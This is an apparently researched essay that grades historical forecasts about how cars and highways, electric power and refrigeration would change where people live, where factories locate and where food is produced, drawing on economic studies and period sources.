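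Marchetti made the same mistake as Wells when he estimated population from area. He reasoned that cars give access to about 60 times as much land as walking, so a city with cars and the density of Hadrian's Rome could hold 60 million people. He combined this with a growth curve and expected Mexico City to level off at around 50 million. It now has about 22 million. People who can travel faster tend to buy larger plots, so density falls as a city's area grows. Wells recognized this, and it should have made both men more careful about predicting total populations.

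Studies of the constant itself are mixed:

- **Washington.** Levinson and Wu, in *The rational locator reexamined*, report that the time people took to drive alone to work did not change between 1957 and 1988, although commutes got longer and roads more congested. Their explanation is that people adjust by changing homes or jobs.
- **Minneapolis–St Paul.** Levinson (2026), in *Trends in Twin Cities Travel Behavior, 1970–2023*, found that the average morning drive alone to work rose from 20.6 minutes in 1970 to 27.0 in 2019, then fell to 21.4 in 2023 as more people worked from home. Total daily travel by people who worked that day went from 70.5 minutes to 90.7 and then to 54.4. Survey methods changed over the period, from home interviews to a smartphone app, but swings of this size are hard to call a constant.
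- **Mobile phones.** The research in *Exploring universal patterns in human home-work commuting from mobile phone data* (2013) covered places including Portugal, Ivory Coast, Saudi Arabia and Boston. Typical commuting times differed between them. Within a single region, though, commuting time hardly depended on distance.
- **Larger cities.** According to *Human Mobility* (2017), congestion delay in American cities grows roughly with population to the power 1.3. If that is the delay for a whole city, doubling the population adds about 23% to each person's delay, which a fixed budget would not allow.

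The review *TTB or not TTB, that is the question*, which covers more than two dozen studies, concludes that travel time is not constant except perhaps at the most aggregate level. Studies also disagree about what might be constant. *Energy and Scaling Laws in Human Travel Behaviour* suggests, from 27 years of national data, that daily travel time is steady for each way of travelling but differs between them, and that people hold fixed the energy they spend.

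The weak version is probably enough for a forecaster. Average commuting time changes by a few minutes over decades, while transport speeds have changed several-fold. Americans averaged 25.0 minutes each way in 2006 and 27.2 in 2024, and commuters in the European Union averaged 25 in 2019, under a different definition. Someone in 1900 who assumed people would use most of the extra speed to live farther out would have been right.

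### What the planners expected

Lewis Mumford, an American writer on cities, made the argument closest to Wells's in his 1925 essay "The Fourth Migration". Americans had already settled the continent, then moved to factory towns, and then to the great financial cities. He argued that a fourth movement was beginning, outward from the cities, because cars, telephones, radio and long-distance power lines had removed the need to crowd together. He was right about the cause and direction of the movement but didn't estimate its size. He hoped planners would guide people into compact new towns, but most went to ordinary suburbs. At first he thought the car would free people from cramped industrial cities, but he later became a prominent critic of urban freeways.

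The Regional Plan of New York and Its Environs, a privately funded plan published in 1929, forecast that the region's population would roughly double, to about 20 million by 1965. The Depression then slowed growth, and the region was still a few million short in 1965. That error is much smaller than Wells's, as one would expect from a forecast that covered 36 years and started from good local data. The plan also proposed a network of highways, many of which the city's master builder, Robert Moses, later built.

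In 1939 the federal Bureau of Public Roads sent Congress its report *Toll Roads and Free Roads*. Congress had asked whether six toll highways across the country could pay for themselves. The Bureau answered that they could not, because too few people drove that far. Most traffic near a big city was going into the city, so the Bureau recommended free expressways that ran to the centre. It saw car owners moving to the edge and the older districts they left decaying, and it hoped that new roads, along with slum clearance, would help the centre recover.

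The Bureau was right about where the traffic was but underestimated how much a good road would attract. The Pennsylvania Turnpike opened in 1940 and soon carried far more traffic than the Bureau had expected. The Bureau's hopes for the centre also failed, because a road that brings shoppers downtown also lets residents move away and still work there.

A second report, *Interregional Highways*, followed in 1944 and proposed 33,920 miles of road. It considered, in this order, the distribution of population, manufacturing, farm output, postwar jobs, the army's strategic network, military bases, and traffic between regions. It also recognised that the routes would shape the cities they entered, and urged care in placing them. But the 1944 act that followed never mentions designing the roads for local commuting, though many people later used the interstates to get home from work.

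### What highways did to central cities

That lack of interest in commuters later gave economists a way to test whether highways caused suburbs. Governments also build roads to places that people are already moving to, so comparing cities with many and few highways isn't enough. Baum-Snow (2007), in *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?*, got around this by using the 1947 national plan, which was meant to connect distant cities and serve defence. Under the plan, some cities were due more highways simply because they lay between other cities.

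He studied 139 metropolitan areas. Between 1950 and 1990 their total population grew by 72%, while the population living inside the central cities' 1950 boundaries fell by 17%. Within official boundaries, the central cities' population grew by 14%, because many cities annexed their suburbs. Austin, Texas, for example, grew from 32 to 218 square miles.

Baum-Snow counted "rays", highways that run from the central business district out to the suburbs, so a road straight through a city counts as two. He used the number of rays in the 1947 plan to predict how many each city got, then compared population change using only that predicted part. This method, called an instrumental variable, works only if the plan affected population through the roads alone, which he checked in two ways. Planned rays had no clear relation to how fast metropolitan areas had grown in the 1940s, although the rays actually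 built did. Planned rays also did not predict changes in central-city population between 1910 and 1950, before the roads existed.

Each ray cut central-city population by about 9%, so a highway through the city, which counts as two rays, cut it by about 18%. Estimates from different samples and methods mostly range from 6% to 14% per ray. Only about half of this effect had appeared by 1970. Baum-Snow calculated that central cities would have grown by 8% without the interstates.

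The "third" is the share of central cities' lag behind their metropolitan areas that the interstates explain. Central city population fell 17% while metropolitan population grew 72%, a gap of 89 percentage points, and the interstates explain 25 of those points. That is 28%, or about 36% on the logarithmic scale he used for his estimates.

Even by Baum-Snow's estimate, about two-thirds of the relative decline had causes other than interstates. In their reply to Baum-Snow, Cox, Gordon and Redfearn (2008) stress rising wealth and better transport in general, and note that suburbs were outgrowing central cities well before 1950, some of them along streetcar lines. Marginal Revolution's *How much did highways really matter for suburbanization?* (2009) quotes the passage. This is a fair objection to the claim that interstates created the suburbs, but it is consistent with Baum-Snow's estimate.

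His study also doesn't separate the car's effect from the highway's. It compares cities with more highways to cities with fewer, in a country where most families in both were getting cars. Without interstates, people with cars would still have driven out along ordinary roads. The car's full effect is therefore probably larger than a third, but there are no carless American cities to measure it against.

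Employers moved out as well. Central cities held half of metropolitan jobs in 1950 and 31% in 1990. Baum-Snow (2011), in *Urban Transport Expansions, Employment Decentralization, and the Spatial Scope of Agglomeration Economies*, found that highways moved homes out considerably more than they moved jobs. Each radial highway displaced about 16% of the central city's working residents. Something other than highways must have drawn many of the firms away.

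### New roads fill up

Engineers and officials in the 1950s generally expected the new highways to relieve congestion and revive downtowns. Wells had been doubtful about city streets, writing that every "new artery" creates new whirlpools of traffic, though he meant jams at the junctions, not extra trips. In 1962 the economist Anthony Downs proposed a law that traffic on urban expressways grows to fill them.

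Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, tested this in 228 metropolitan areas, using data from 1983, 1993 and 2003. To rule out the possibility that traffic causes roads, they predicted where highways would go from the 1947 highway plan, the railways of 1898, and the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850. An explorer's route is unlikely to have affected driving in 2003 except through the roads that later followed it.

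Their preferred estimate is that 10% more interstate lane length brings 10.3% more driving on the interstates. Simple comparisons over time give 10%. With the explorers' routes alone the figure falls to 7.5%, so the exact match is less certain than the word "law" suggests, but every version has new traffic taking up most of the new space. They also looked for the sources of the extra driving:

| Source of the new traffic | Share of the increase |
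|---|---|
| Trucks and other commercial driving | 19–29% |
| Residents driving more | 9–39% |
| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
| Drivers switching from other roads | 0–10% |

The top ends of these ranges add up to 99% and the bottom ends to only 33%, so part of the increase may have some other source. The share for switching was surprisingly small. If it is right, a new interstate does little to reduce traffic on older streets nearby. Duranton and Turner also found no sign that adding buses reduces traffic, presumably because other drivers take the space that bus passengers leave.

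New lanes caused only a small part of the growth in traffic. In the average metropolitan area, interstate driving roughly doubled between 1983 and 2003 while lane length grew by only 12%, so each lane carried nearly twice as many vehicles at the end as at the start. If driving grows in proportion to lane length, the new lanes account for about a sixth of the increase. The rest came from changes in population, incomes and habits.

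Even with congestion, living farther out still made sense, because drivers lost far less time to traffic than they had gained from the highways. Baum-Snow cites 1992 data in which traffic moved about 16% faster on uncongested roads than at busy times.

### Parking and the people left behind

The need for parking follows from the same geometry that Wells used, but he mentions car storage mainly as a business that carriers might run. A parked car needs about 300 square feet, including its share of the aisle. If 100,000 people drive alone to a city centre, their cars need 30 million square feet on one level, or slightly more than a square mile. That is about a third of the area of a centre with a radius of one mile. A streetcar drops off its passengers and leaves, so nobody had faced this problem on the same scale before.

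Wells came closer on segregation. He expected the spreading city to sort "various types of people" into different districts, and described suburbs for golfers, gardeners and horse owners. He assumed that poorer people would spread out too as their work moved, but in the United States many of them stayed in the old centre while better-off people left. Baum-Snow found that central cities lost people faster in decades when incomes rose faster, which is consistent with people leaving when they can afford to.

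Race was a large part of this. Baum-Snow cites other economists who attribute some of the movement to crime, the desegregation of city schools, and white residents' reactions to the changing racial make-up of central cities. That make-up changed partly because of migration out of the rural South, which the committee of 1937 had expected the cotton picker to cause. So people leaving southern farms and people leaving northern cities, which forecasters considered separately, were connected. Someone who knew only about cars would have predicted suburbs, but not that so many of them would be nearly all white.

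### How much of it was policy?

Governments made several decisions that the forecasters had treated as consequences of the car, though car ownership did not make them inevitable. From 1956 the federal government paid 90% of the cost of building the interstates, and the system grew to 43,420 miles by 1990. Federal mortgage insurance, which began in 1934, favoured new houses in white suburbs over older and Black neighbourhoods.

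But federal policy was not responsible for all the spreading that Baum-Snow attributes to highways. Before 1956, states were already financing highways with bonds repaid from tolls, and Baum-Snow notes that fast-growing cities with few planned routes built their own. Without the federal programme, there would still have been some highways, probably with tolls, and some spreading, but less of both. He also cites research showing that cities around the world have spread out under very different systems of local government.

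The British had cars too, but after the Second World War planners kept a green belt around London largely free of new building. This is one reason Greater London's radius is about 14 miles and New York's is about 33. Yet the average British commute in 2019 was 30 minutes, against 27.6 in the United States, though the two surveys asked slightly different questions. Some Londoners moved to towns beyond the belt and travelled across it to work.

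## Did electricity disperse industry, as its promoters forecast?

Electricity brought factory work to many rural American counties between 1910 and 1940, but its promoters were wrong to forecast that it would break up the big cities and big factories. Many of the employers who later left city centres moved only to the suburbs. The promoters were right that power would reach the villages, but they gave manufacturers too little reason to move there.

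### From steam to wires

The promoters based their forecast on the limits of steam. Small steam engines waste much of their coal, and shafts and belts can carry an engine's power only a short distance. Manufacturers therefore ran many machines from one big engine, and built where coal was cheap to deliver and workers lived nearby. Electricity can travel far by wire and drive motors of any size. The promoters reasoned that factories could leave Philadelphia if power cost the same in a village as it did there.

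The Russian anarchist and geographer Peter Kropotkin made an early case for combining farming with manufacturing in *The industrial village of the future* (1888), an essay he later worked into the book *Fields, Factories and Workshops*. In the preface to the 1912 edition, he reviewed his forecasts and decided that events had confirmed them. Some villages were using water power to supply electricity to workshops, and some cities used the generators that lit them at night to drive small machines by day. Factory inspectors' figures also showed that small British firms were surviving alongside huge ones. Those figures were a fair reply to economists who thought small industry was doomed, but they didn't show that industry was moving to the country, because small firms can also survive in cities.

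By the 1920s the idea had supporters with otherwise very different views. In an undated newspaper article, *Decentralization of Industry Would Be of Great Benefit to the Nation*, the utility magnate Samuel Insull wrote that he saw no reason why specialised manufacturing could not run as economically in the country as in the city. According to Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*, Lewis Mumford expected the car to spread people out and thought that a motor on each machine would allow small automated plants, possibly even in farmhouses.

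### Giant Power

Gifford Pinchot, governor of Pennsylvania, put the most detailed version before a legislature in 1925. He had commissioned a survey from the engineer Morris Cooke, with a budget of $35,000. The plan, called Giant Power, worked like this:

1. New companies would build very large power stations at the mouths of coal mines in the west of the state, which would save hauling the coal.
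2. The stations would extract saleable chemicals from the coal before burning it.
3. High-voltage lines would carry the power east to the industrial cities, and branch lines would supply small cities and farming areas on the way.
4. The state would regulate the companies closely, hold down prices and help farmers form cooperatives to distribute the power.

Pinchot told the legislators that electricity would reverse the concentration of industry and the growth of slums. He added that this depended on politics, because a private monopoly, an "evil spider", would otherwise control power across the country.

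Cooke's team got much of its evidence from Ontario, where a public utility already served farms. Sholdice (2014), in *It is the finest piece of government work that I know of*, reports that farmers in Toronto Township paid 6.21 cents per kilowatt-hour, a rate due to fall to 3.92 cents once the local system had paid off its debt. Pennsylvania's farmers paid well over 7 cents. Those figures were good evidence that farmers could have cheaper power, but not that any factory would move to get it.

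The utilities objected mainly to the state's powers. Under the plan they would have had to split generation from transmission, and the state could have taken over the new companies using money the companies had set aside. Regulators would also have based prices on what a company had prudently invested instead of on the market value of its assets. *Technology and public policy* (Hughes, 1976) describes opponents who saw the plan as a radical challenge to how the industry worked. At joint hearings in early 1926, an engineer named Harold Buck cited Ontario as an example of the harm government could do in the business. The legislature blocked the plan.

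The industry had an alternative called Superpower, which a federally funded study had recommended for the Northeast. It called for similar engineering, with privately financed stations of 60,000 to 300,000 kilowatts and lines of 110,000 to 220,000 volts. Time's *Hoover and "SuperPower"* reported that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover had called state regulators to a conference to advance it. The two sides disagreed less about the equipment than about who would own it and whom it would serve. Private utilities had little interest in villages, since a mile of line could reach 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in the country.

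### Ford's villages

From about 1920, Henry Ford opened small factories in the Michigan countryside on his own initiative, many of them in old mills, and gave workers time off for planting and harvest. He preferred small dams to a grid, and said "streams are better transmission lines than wires". His experiment therefore tested whether a manufacturer could run small rural plants, but not whether long-distance power would lead other manufacturers to build them.

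By 1924 Henry Ford had 17 men making screws and carburetor parts at Nankin Mills, 25 mechanics at Plymouth, 150 women at Phoenix and 350 men at Northville. These village plants employed 542 people in total, while his River Rouge complex outside Detroit employed around 100,000 by 1929. The village plants sent their parts to his big plants, so they depended on the kind of factory they were supposed to replace.

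The University of Massachusetts Press's summary of Howard Segal's history *Recasting the Machine Age* counts 19 plants within 60 miles of Ford's headquarters. A company history page, *Village Industries*, counts more than 30, including some in other states. Some lasted a long time. The Northville plant operated into the early 1980s and the Dundee plant from 1936 to 1954, according to The Henry Ford, a museum in Dearborn.

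Ford claimed that his costs were lower in the villages, but according to Invention & Technology, the villages would probably have shown a loss if he had counted idle property and unfinished projects. He also found small workforces less prone to labour agitation, and avoiding unions may have been one of his aims. Other manufacturers had no obvious reason to accept such losses.

In 1921 and 1922 Ford offered to take over a federal dam and two nitrogen plants at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. He planned a chain of small towns running on hydroelectric power, which one newspaper described as a city 75 miles long. He predicted that hundreds of similar projects would follow "in no time", but the government turned down his offer.

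### What happened inside factories

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned a long iron shaft. Belts carried the motion to more shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and a belt from the shaft above drove each machine. The economist Warren Devine described the drawbacks in 1983. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop a whole floor. Managers placed machines to suit the shafts instead of the order of the work. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short.

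At first, most factory owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts that drove the machines. This saved some power but changed little else. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine. Without the shafts, they could put everything on one floor in the order the work required, let in daylight through the roof and run cranes overhead. Power was only a few percent of most manufacturers' costs, so the new layout was worth more than the saving on fuel.

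The economic historian Paul David used this story in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet visibly raised productivity. Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. David gave several reasons for the delay. It rarely paid owners to scrap buildings and steam engines that still worked. Electricity stayed expensive until utilities built large stations. Engineers and architects also had to learn to design factories without shafts.

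*Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, 2020) reports that electricity provided more than half of factory power by 1920 and over 80% by 1930. It cites an estimate by David and Gavin Wright that electricity accounted for half of a fivefold rise in the growth rate of productivity in the 1920s. These changes came some forty years after Edison's station opened, close to the fifty years that Ogburn's team had found for important inventions. Pinchot and Ford were therefore making their forecasts just as manufacturers were discovering what electricity was useful for.

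Manufacturers found that electricity favored large factories over small workshops. The promoters had noticed that it could drive a small machine as easily as a large one, but it also let owners keep adding motors without worrying about the capacity of a steam engine. Gaggl and colleagues report that electricity greatly increased the most efficient size of a factory. It also suited the assembly line, where semi-skilled workers replaced craftsmen who knew how to make the whole product.

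### Why the edge of the city won

A one-storey plant needs a lot of land. A plant with 200,000 square feet of floor covers a little under an acre if it has five storeys and 4.6 acres if it has one. If 500 workers drive there and each car takes 300 square feet, parking adds another 3.4 acres. The one-storey plant with parking then needs nearly nine times as much land as the five-storey plant without it, which makes a site in the city centre very expensive.

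Land costs even less in a village, but a village has few workers. Nankin Mills had ten or eleven houses, which may be enough for a plant with 17 workers but not for one with 500. At the edge of a city, an employer could hire from tens of thousands of people who came by tram and later by car. Trucks also freed plants from having to stand beside a railway or a dock. From the edge of a city, a driver could reach suppliers and customers in the city within an hour. The same truck could serve a village, but every trip cost more.

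Carlton observed in Popular Science Monthly in 1906 that new shops covered more ground and stood farther apart, and that factories and houses were going up in the suburbs. He thought the age of decentralisation was "just ahead", and he also expected population to flow back to the rural districts. The big shift of jobs out of central cities came only after 1950, as highways spread.

### Did power lines bring factories to the countryside?

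Gaggl and colleagues tested the forecast fairly directly. High-voltage lines hardly existed in 1910, and by 1940 the average county had about 209 kilometres of them. Because utilities built lines where industry was already growing, the researchers predicted each county's lines from the hydroelectric potential within 50 miles, which depends mostly on slopes and stream flow. Baum-Snow had used the 1947 highway plan in the same way.

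They found that every extra 100 kilometres of line lowered farmers' share of working men by 0.72 percentage points and raised the share of semi-skilled machine workers by 0.86 points. The effect came from thinly populated counties, where 100 kilometres of line raised manufacturing's share of jobs by about 1.3 points. There was no clear effect in the most densely populated seventh of counties. So Pinchot was partly right, because power lines brought factory jobs to places that had lived mainly by farming.

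How much they brought is less certain. The estimates for farmers and machine workers are more than five times as large as those from simple comparisons. Counties with the most hydroelectric potential also had more industry to begin with. In 1910, 9.1% of their working men were machine workers, compared with 3.9% in the counties with the least potential. The researchers adjusted for this, but places with fast rivers may have attracted factories for other reasons as well.

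Gaggl and colleagues calculate that electrification explains about 36% of the rise in manufacturing's share of jobs nationwide. They multiply an average effect by the roughly 400 kilometres of new line in the average man's county, but that average includes cities where they found no clear effect. Thinly populated counties held about 55% of the population. If we count only those counties, and assume each gained the American county average of 206 kilometres of line, electrification explains about a fifth of the rise. This estimate is rough, but it seems closer to what they found.

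### What electricity did for farms

Farms got power later, and it had nearly the opposite effect. Fewer than 10% of farms had electricity in 1930, and nearly all had it by 1960. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) tracked the distance from each of 2,162 rural counties to the nearest large power plant as new plants opened. A typical plant produced about ten times as much power as all the rural customers near it could have used, so utilities probably hadn't chosen its site to serve them.

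In counties where the distance to the nearest power plant shrank, farm employment and farm population fell less than elsewhere. A loss of manufacturing jobs roughly offset this relative gain, and total population hardly changed. Electricity slowed the move off the land, as its promoters had hoped, but it did so by making farmers' lives better rather than by drawing in industry. About 60% of the benefit came from improvements to the home, such as pumped water and washing machines.

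Lewis and Severnini estimate that the typical farm household would have given up 24% of its annual income to get electricity. That figure depends on a very large extrapolation. A plant ten miles closer raised the share of farms with power by only about a third of a percentage point, and they scaled up the accompanying small change in land values to estimate what full service was worth to a farm with no power. If a nearby plant also raised land values in other ways, the figure is too high.

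They also found that counties where access to electricity improved mostly in the 1930s had 15% more people by 2000 than similar counties where it improved mostly in the 1940s and 1950s, although everyone had power by 1960. This is an example of path dependence, where an early event determines a lasting outcome. The extra jobs were mostly in shops, construction and services, and manufacturing gained little. Near big cities, early access led to suburbs being built on farmland. In remote counties, farming grew and other businesses followed.

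### Dams and the Tennessee Valley

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933, around the dam that Ford had tried to lease. The economists Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti compared its region with others, including places where Congress had considered but never approved similar authorities. Both farm and factory employment grew faster in the valley while it received federal subsidies. After the subsidies ended, the farm gains disappeared but the factory gains kept growing, which suggests that the plants had begun to benefit from being near one another (agglomeration). Kline and Moretti also concluded that the rest of the country lost about as much from this clustering as the valley gained. The programme appears to have moved industry to a poor region, but the Authority also built roads and improved rivers, so the shift can't be attributed to electricity alone.

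Severnini's separate study of hydroelectric dams comes closer to isolating the effect of electric power. He compared counties with dams to counties with similar hydroelectric potential but no dam. Dams built before 1950 attracted people and jobs, and the gains kept growing for decades. Later dams had no such effect, partly because better transmission lines had made a dam's power about as cheap far away as nearby. Hoover Dam was already supplying Los Angeles, about 200 miles away, in 1936.

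Rural places attracted industry most strongly when they had cheap power that their rivals couldn't get. Once transmission lines reached everywhere, power gave a manufacturer no reason to prefer a village to a suburb. This counts against Pinchot and Mumford's forecast that long-distance transmission would draw industry out of the cities.

Connecting a poor village to the grid may also change little. In 41 Rwandan communities that joined the grid up to ten years earlier, Masselus and co-authors (2024) found that almost half of households still had no connection. Connected households used little electricity, and their use had not grown. Lewis and Severnini suspect that credit explains part of the difference from the United States, where families in the 1930s could borrow cheaply to wire a house and buy appliances.

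### Grading the forecasts

| Forecast | Mechanism | Direction | Size | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlton, 1906 | Electric power and trolleys loosen the centre's hold | Right | None | Suburbs, right; rural districts, mostly wrong | "Just ahead" |
| Ford, early 1920s | Small dams power village plants | Wrong, except at his own firm | 500 to 1,000 workers should be enough for a factory | Michigan streams, Tennessee Valley | "In no time" |
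| Pinchot, 1925 | Cheap power by wire, under state control | Right for rural factory jobs, wrong for cities | None | Small towns and farms, partly right | None |
| Mumford, early 1930s | A motor on each machine allows small plants | Wrong: factories grew | None | Mountain regions, Asia, Africa, South America | None |

Carlton's forecast was the most accurate, though he was partly describing what he could already see. None of the four estimated how many people or jobs would move, so even the accurate forecasts would have been little help to someone deciding where to build a road or a school.

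Several of the forecasts came true, but not in the way the forecasters expected. Factories left the old centres, but trucks, highways and the need for land contributed more to the move than cheap power in the villages. Farm families got electricity through loans from the federal Rural Electrification Administration, which Cooke went on to head, rather than through Giant Power. By 1955 the agency had financed over 1.4 million miles of line. Industry in Asia came to rival that of Europe and the United States, as Mumford expected, but he thought water power would be the reason, and China's factories have run mostly on coal.

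Pinchot's warning about the "evil spider" proved more accurate than his hopes for the slums. A few holding companies gained control of much of the private power industry during the 1920s, and in 1935 Congress passed a law to break them up.

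## How did refrigeration change where food is grown, and was that foreseen?

Refrigeration let cities buy fresh meat, butter and fruit from farms thousands of miles away. People who hoped to profit from this trade predicted it years before it began. They were right about its direction, and one of them also correctly predicted the cost of freight. They missed much of what followed in the exporting countries. Forecasts of how refrigerators would change shopping are hard to find.

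### Ice, beef and Chicago

The cold trade began with natural ice, which companies cut from lakes and rivers in winter and stored in insulated buildings. By the 1850s they sold enough for almost every American to have iced drinks and a home icebox, according to Chicago Public Library's *Ice*.

Gustavus Swift, who had come to Chicago to ship cattle, wanted to ship beef instead because a carcass costs less to move than a steer. Andrew Chase designed boxes of ice and brine for each end of Swift's rail cars, with vents that let the chilled air pass over the meat. According to Pacyga's *Slaughterhouse*, a history of Chicago's stockyards, Swift's company alone was using 450,000 tons of ice by the 1880s. Each car took on about 1,000 pounds at every icing station on a four-day trip east.

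Chicago's stockyards received 3 million cattle and hogs in 1870 and 12 million in 1890 (Encyclopedia of Chicago). In 1900 the city had 25,000 of the country's 68,000 packinghouse workers (Clio, *Union Stock Yards*). The historian William Cronon wrote in *Nature's Metropolis* that dressed beef, from animals slaughtered before shipping, made the whole country and Great Britain part of Chicago's hinterland (quoted in the blog Every Goddamn Day, 2019).

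Ice was only one reason for Chicago's lead. The city was close to the cattle ranges, and competing railways kept its freight rates low, according to the West Philadelphia Collaborative History. A book excerpt on the history site Bunk also cites collusion and predatory pricing as reasons. The lead didn't last. The big packers soon built plants nearer the cattle, in Kansas City, Omaha and Fort Worth. Later, refrigerated trucks helped end meatpacking in Chicago, according to the city's public broadcaster WTTW.

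Eastern butchers and the railways both expected to lose money from dressed beef. The butchers made their living by slaughtering cattle locally, and in 1887 they formed the Butchers' National Protective Association to keep Chicago beef out. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Ice Can Teach Us About Alternative Meat* recounts that many customers sided with them because they thought meat from a distant slaughterhouse was unnatural and unsafe. The railways made more from live animals and at first refused to carry the new refrigerated cars, so the packers bought their own. The packers went on to undercut most of the butchers, as the butchers had feared.

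The national trade in fresh fruit began when the packers started renting their refrigerated cars to fruit and vegetable growers. In 1907 two western railways started their own service, the Pacific Fruit Express, according to The Packer's *A look back*. Growers in each region could specialise in what grew best there, such as peaches in Georgia and apples in Washington. In 1900, Watkins had forecast a similar trade between hemispheres.

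### Mutton from the other side of the world

Australia and New Zealand had far more sheep than their people could eat, and New Zealand farmers had been boiling down the surplus for tallow. A Mr M'Call argued in a speech reported in 1869, now in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, that Britain should either send its surplus people to the food or bring the food to them. This choice between migration and trade was a good description of what was at stake.

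Thomas Sutcliffe Mort, a Sydney businessman, invested in bringing food to where people lived. In 1875 he said that one country's abundance would soon make up for another's shortage, because "cold arrests all change". He complained that "where the people are the food is not". Papers Past's *The Earth and Its Fulness*, a 1912 newspaper article, reprints the speech.

*Mort's Freezing Process*, a September 1875 report on Papers Past, put Mort's spending at over £100,000 and used the ice trade to estimate how much cooling a shipment of meat would need. Ships carrying 500 tons of ice from Boston to Calcutta lost about one ton a day. A cargo of frozen meat would hold as much cold as 200 tons of ice, so it should lose the equivalent of no more than half a ton of ice a day, which a small machine could replace. The report put the whole cost of getting the meat to London at a penny a pound and predicted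 success within twelve months.

Exporting frozen meat from Australia took longer than expected. In 1873 James Harrison, another Australian pioneer, sent meat to sea in an ice-cooled chamber. The ice melted faster than he expected, the crew threw the meat overboard, and the loss ruined him, according to the Australian Science and Technology Heritage Centre (1988). Mort had machinery installed on the ship *Northam* in 1877, but after delays it sailed without his meat, and he died soon afterwards. Australia's first frozen cargo left for Britain in 1879.

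New Zealand followed in 1882, when the sailing ship *Dunedin* carried about 5,000 sheep carcasses to London. Inspectors condemned only one, and the voyage made a £4,700 profit, according to The Citizen. Investors in Sydney had been considering something like it since at least 1868, when nearly 300 people met to back Mort's plan, but The Times of London called the feat "unimaginable, a very few days ago".

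Newspapers made several forecasts that July:

- **Settlers and exports.** Auckland's The Evening Star expected "almost limitless" growth in meat exports. It also expected worried British landowners to emigrate to New Zealand with their capital, along with a crowd of farm workers.
- **British farms.** The Times, as the Evening Star quoted it, said it was "impossible to say where this will end". It advised British landowners to plant forests, and the unemployed to go where the food came from.
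- **Small farmers.** The Wairarapa Daily's *The Frozen Meat Trade* thought mutton would pay both the "shepherd king" and the smallholder, at between fifteen shillings and a pound a head.
- **Freight.** The Otago Times doubted that sailing ships could carry meat for less than threepence a pound.

The Otago Times was soon proved wrong. NZETC's *The Carriage of Frozen Meat*, from a pamphlet of the 1890s, put the rate at a penny a pound, close to the figure Mort had given roughly seventeen years earlier.

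### What the trade did to New Zealand

The export forecast was right. New Zealand sold 2.3 million sheep carcasses abroad in 1895 and 5.8 million in 1910, according to *Sheep farming* in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia. The national flock grew from 12.4 million in 1882 to 20.2 million in 1901, according to an account of the trade's first twenty years on the Christchurch City Libraries website, although some critics had predicted that exporting so many sheep would exhaust the soil.

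Farms also became smaller. A sheep kept for wool typically had about two acres, and farming for meat used the land more intensively, so owners of big sheep stations had a reason to divide them. *Refrigeration and Distribution* (Greasley and Oxley, 2005) reports that the land in freehold estates of more than 10,000 acres fell from 7.8 million acres in 1892 to 3.5 million in 1910. Dairying did well on the wetter land of the North Island, and the 1901 census counted slightly more people there than in the South Island for the first time in forty years.

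Most of the expected settlers did not come to New Zealand. Net immigration was 25,000 to 38,000 a year in the mid-1870s, before the frozen trade existed. Around the banking crisis of 1887–89 more people left than arrived, and from 1900 to 1914 the net gain was only about 10,000 to 14,000 a year. In the choice M'Call described, Britain had brought the food home, which gave its people less reason to move to where it was produced. The trade seems to have moved people within New Zealand more than it drew them there.

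Nobody in the 1882 newspapers predicted who would gain. From 1890 to 1913, New Zealand's output per person grew 1.29% a year but real wages grew only 0.33%, because most of the gain went into higher land prices. Greasley and Oxley estimated that when export prices rose 10% relative to import prices, land prices rose 19% relative to wages. Export prices rose about 60% relative to import prices between 1890 and 1920. That implies a rise of about 114% in land prices relative to wages, and the actual rise was about 100%. (Greasley and Oxley write that real land prices tripled from the mid-1890s to 1920, but their annual figures show them roughly doubling.) The Wairarapa Daily was therefore right about smallholders who owned their land, but wrong if it meant workers in general.

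These estimates measure the effect of export prices, which depended on more than refrigeration. Greasley and Oxley's figures for other countries provide a rough check. Between the late 1880s and 1911, the price of land relative to wages rose by a factor of about 2.0 in New Zealand and about 1.8 in the United States. American beef exports were collapsing in the later part of that period, so something other than frozen meat was raising land prices in both countries.

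Other changes in New Zealand also affected who settled where. The government extinguished Māori land rights in the North Island, taxed large estates more heavily, bought some of them back and lent money to settlers. Te Ara's *Refrigerated meat shipments* adds that farmers were already crossbreeding sheep and sowing better grasses before 1882, and that the trade needed railways. It's hard to see how farmers could have sold fresh mutton and butter in London without refrigeration, but a writer in 1907 overstated its effect by claiming that the country would be "an immense sheep-walk" without it.

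The comparison with South America shows how much the result depended on who owned the land. Over the same years, land values rose 3.4 times relative to wages in Argentina and 4.0 times in Uruguay, where land ownership was much more concentrated. Even complete knowledge of refrigerated ships wouldn't have let a forecaster predict whether a country would end up with family dairy farms or vast cattle estates.

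### Argentina replaces Chicago

Chicago dominated Britain's refrigerated beef market only briefly. American exporters sent Britain 1,095 hundredweight of refrigerated beef in 1874. Exports then boomed, but by 1913 they had fallen to 1,462 hundredweight, according to the *Report on the trade in refrigerated beef, mutton and lamb*, a British study from 1925. By 1913 the trade had moved to Argentina, and American packers had started moving there in 1907.

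Refrigerated ships made it possible for Argentina to switch from exporting live cattle to exporting beef. A British ban on live Argentine cattle helped bring about the switch, because ranchers who could no longer ship live animals sold them to the freezing works instead. The ban coincided with the South African War, labour troubles in Chicago and an Australian drought, all of which raised demand for Argentine beef. A forecaster would have needed to foresee the ban to get the date of the switch right.

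On the scale used for earlier forecasts, the main ones about refrigerated shipping come out like this:

| Forecast | Mechanism | Direction | Size | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mort, 1875 | Cold stops decay, so surplus food can travel | Right | A penny a pound; right by the 1890s | Australia to Britain; right | About a year; the first cargo took four |
| Evening Star, 1882 | Profitable exports and frightened British landowners | Right for exports, mostly wrong for settlers | "Almost limitless" | New Zealand | None |
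| The Times, 1882 | Imports undercut British farms | Right that imports would grow | None | Britain | None |
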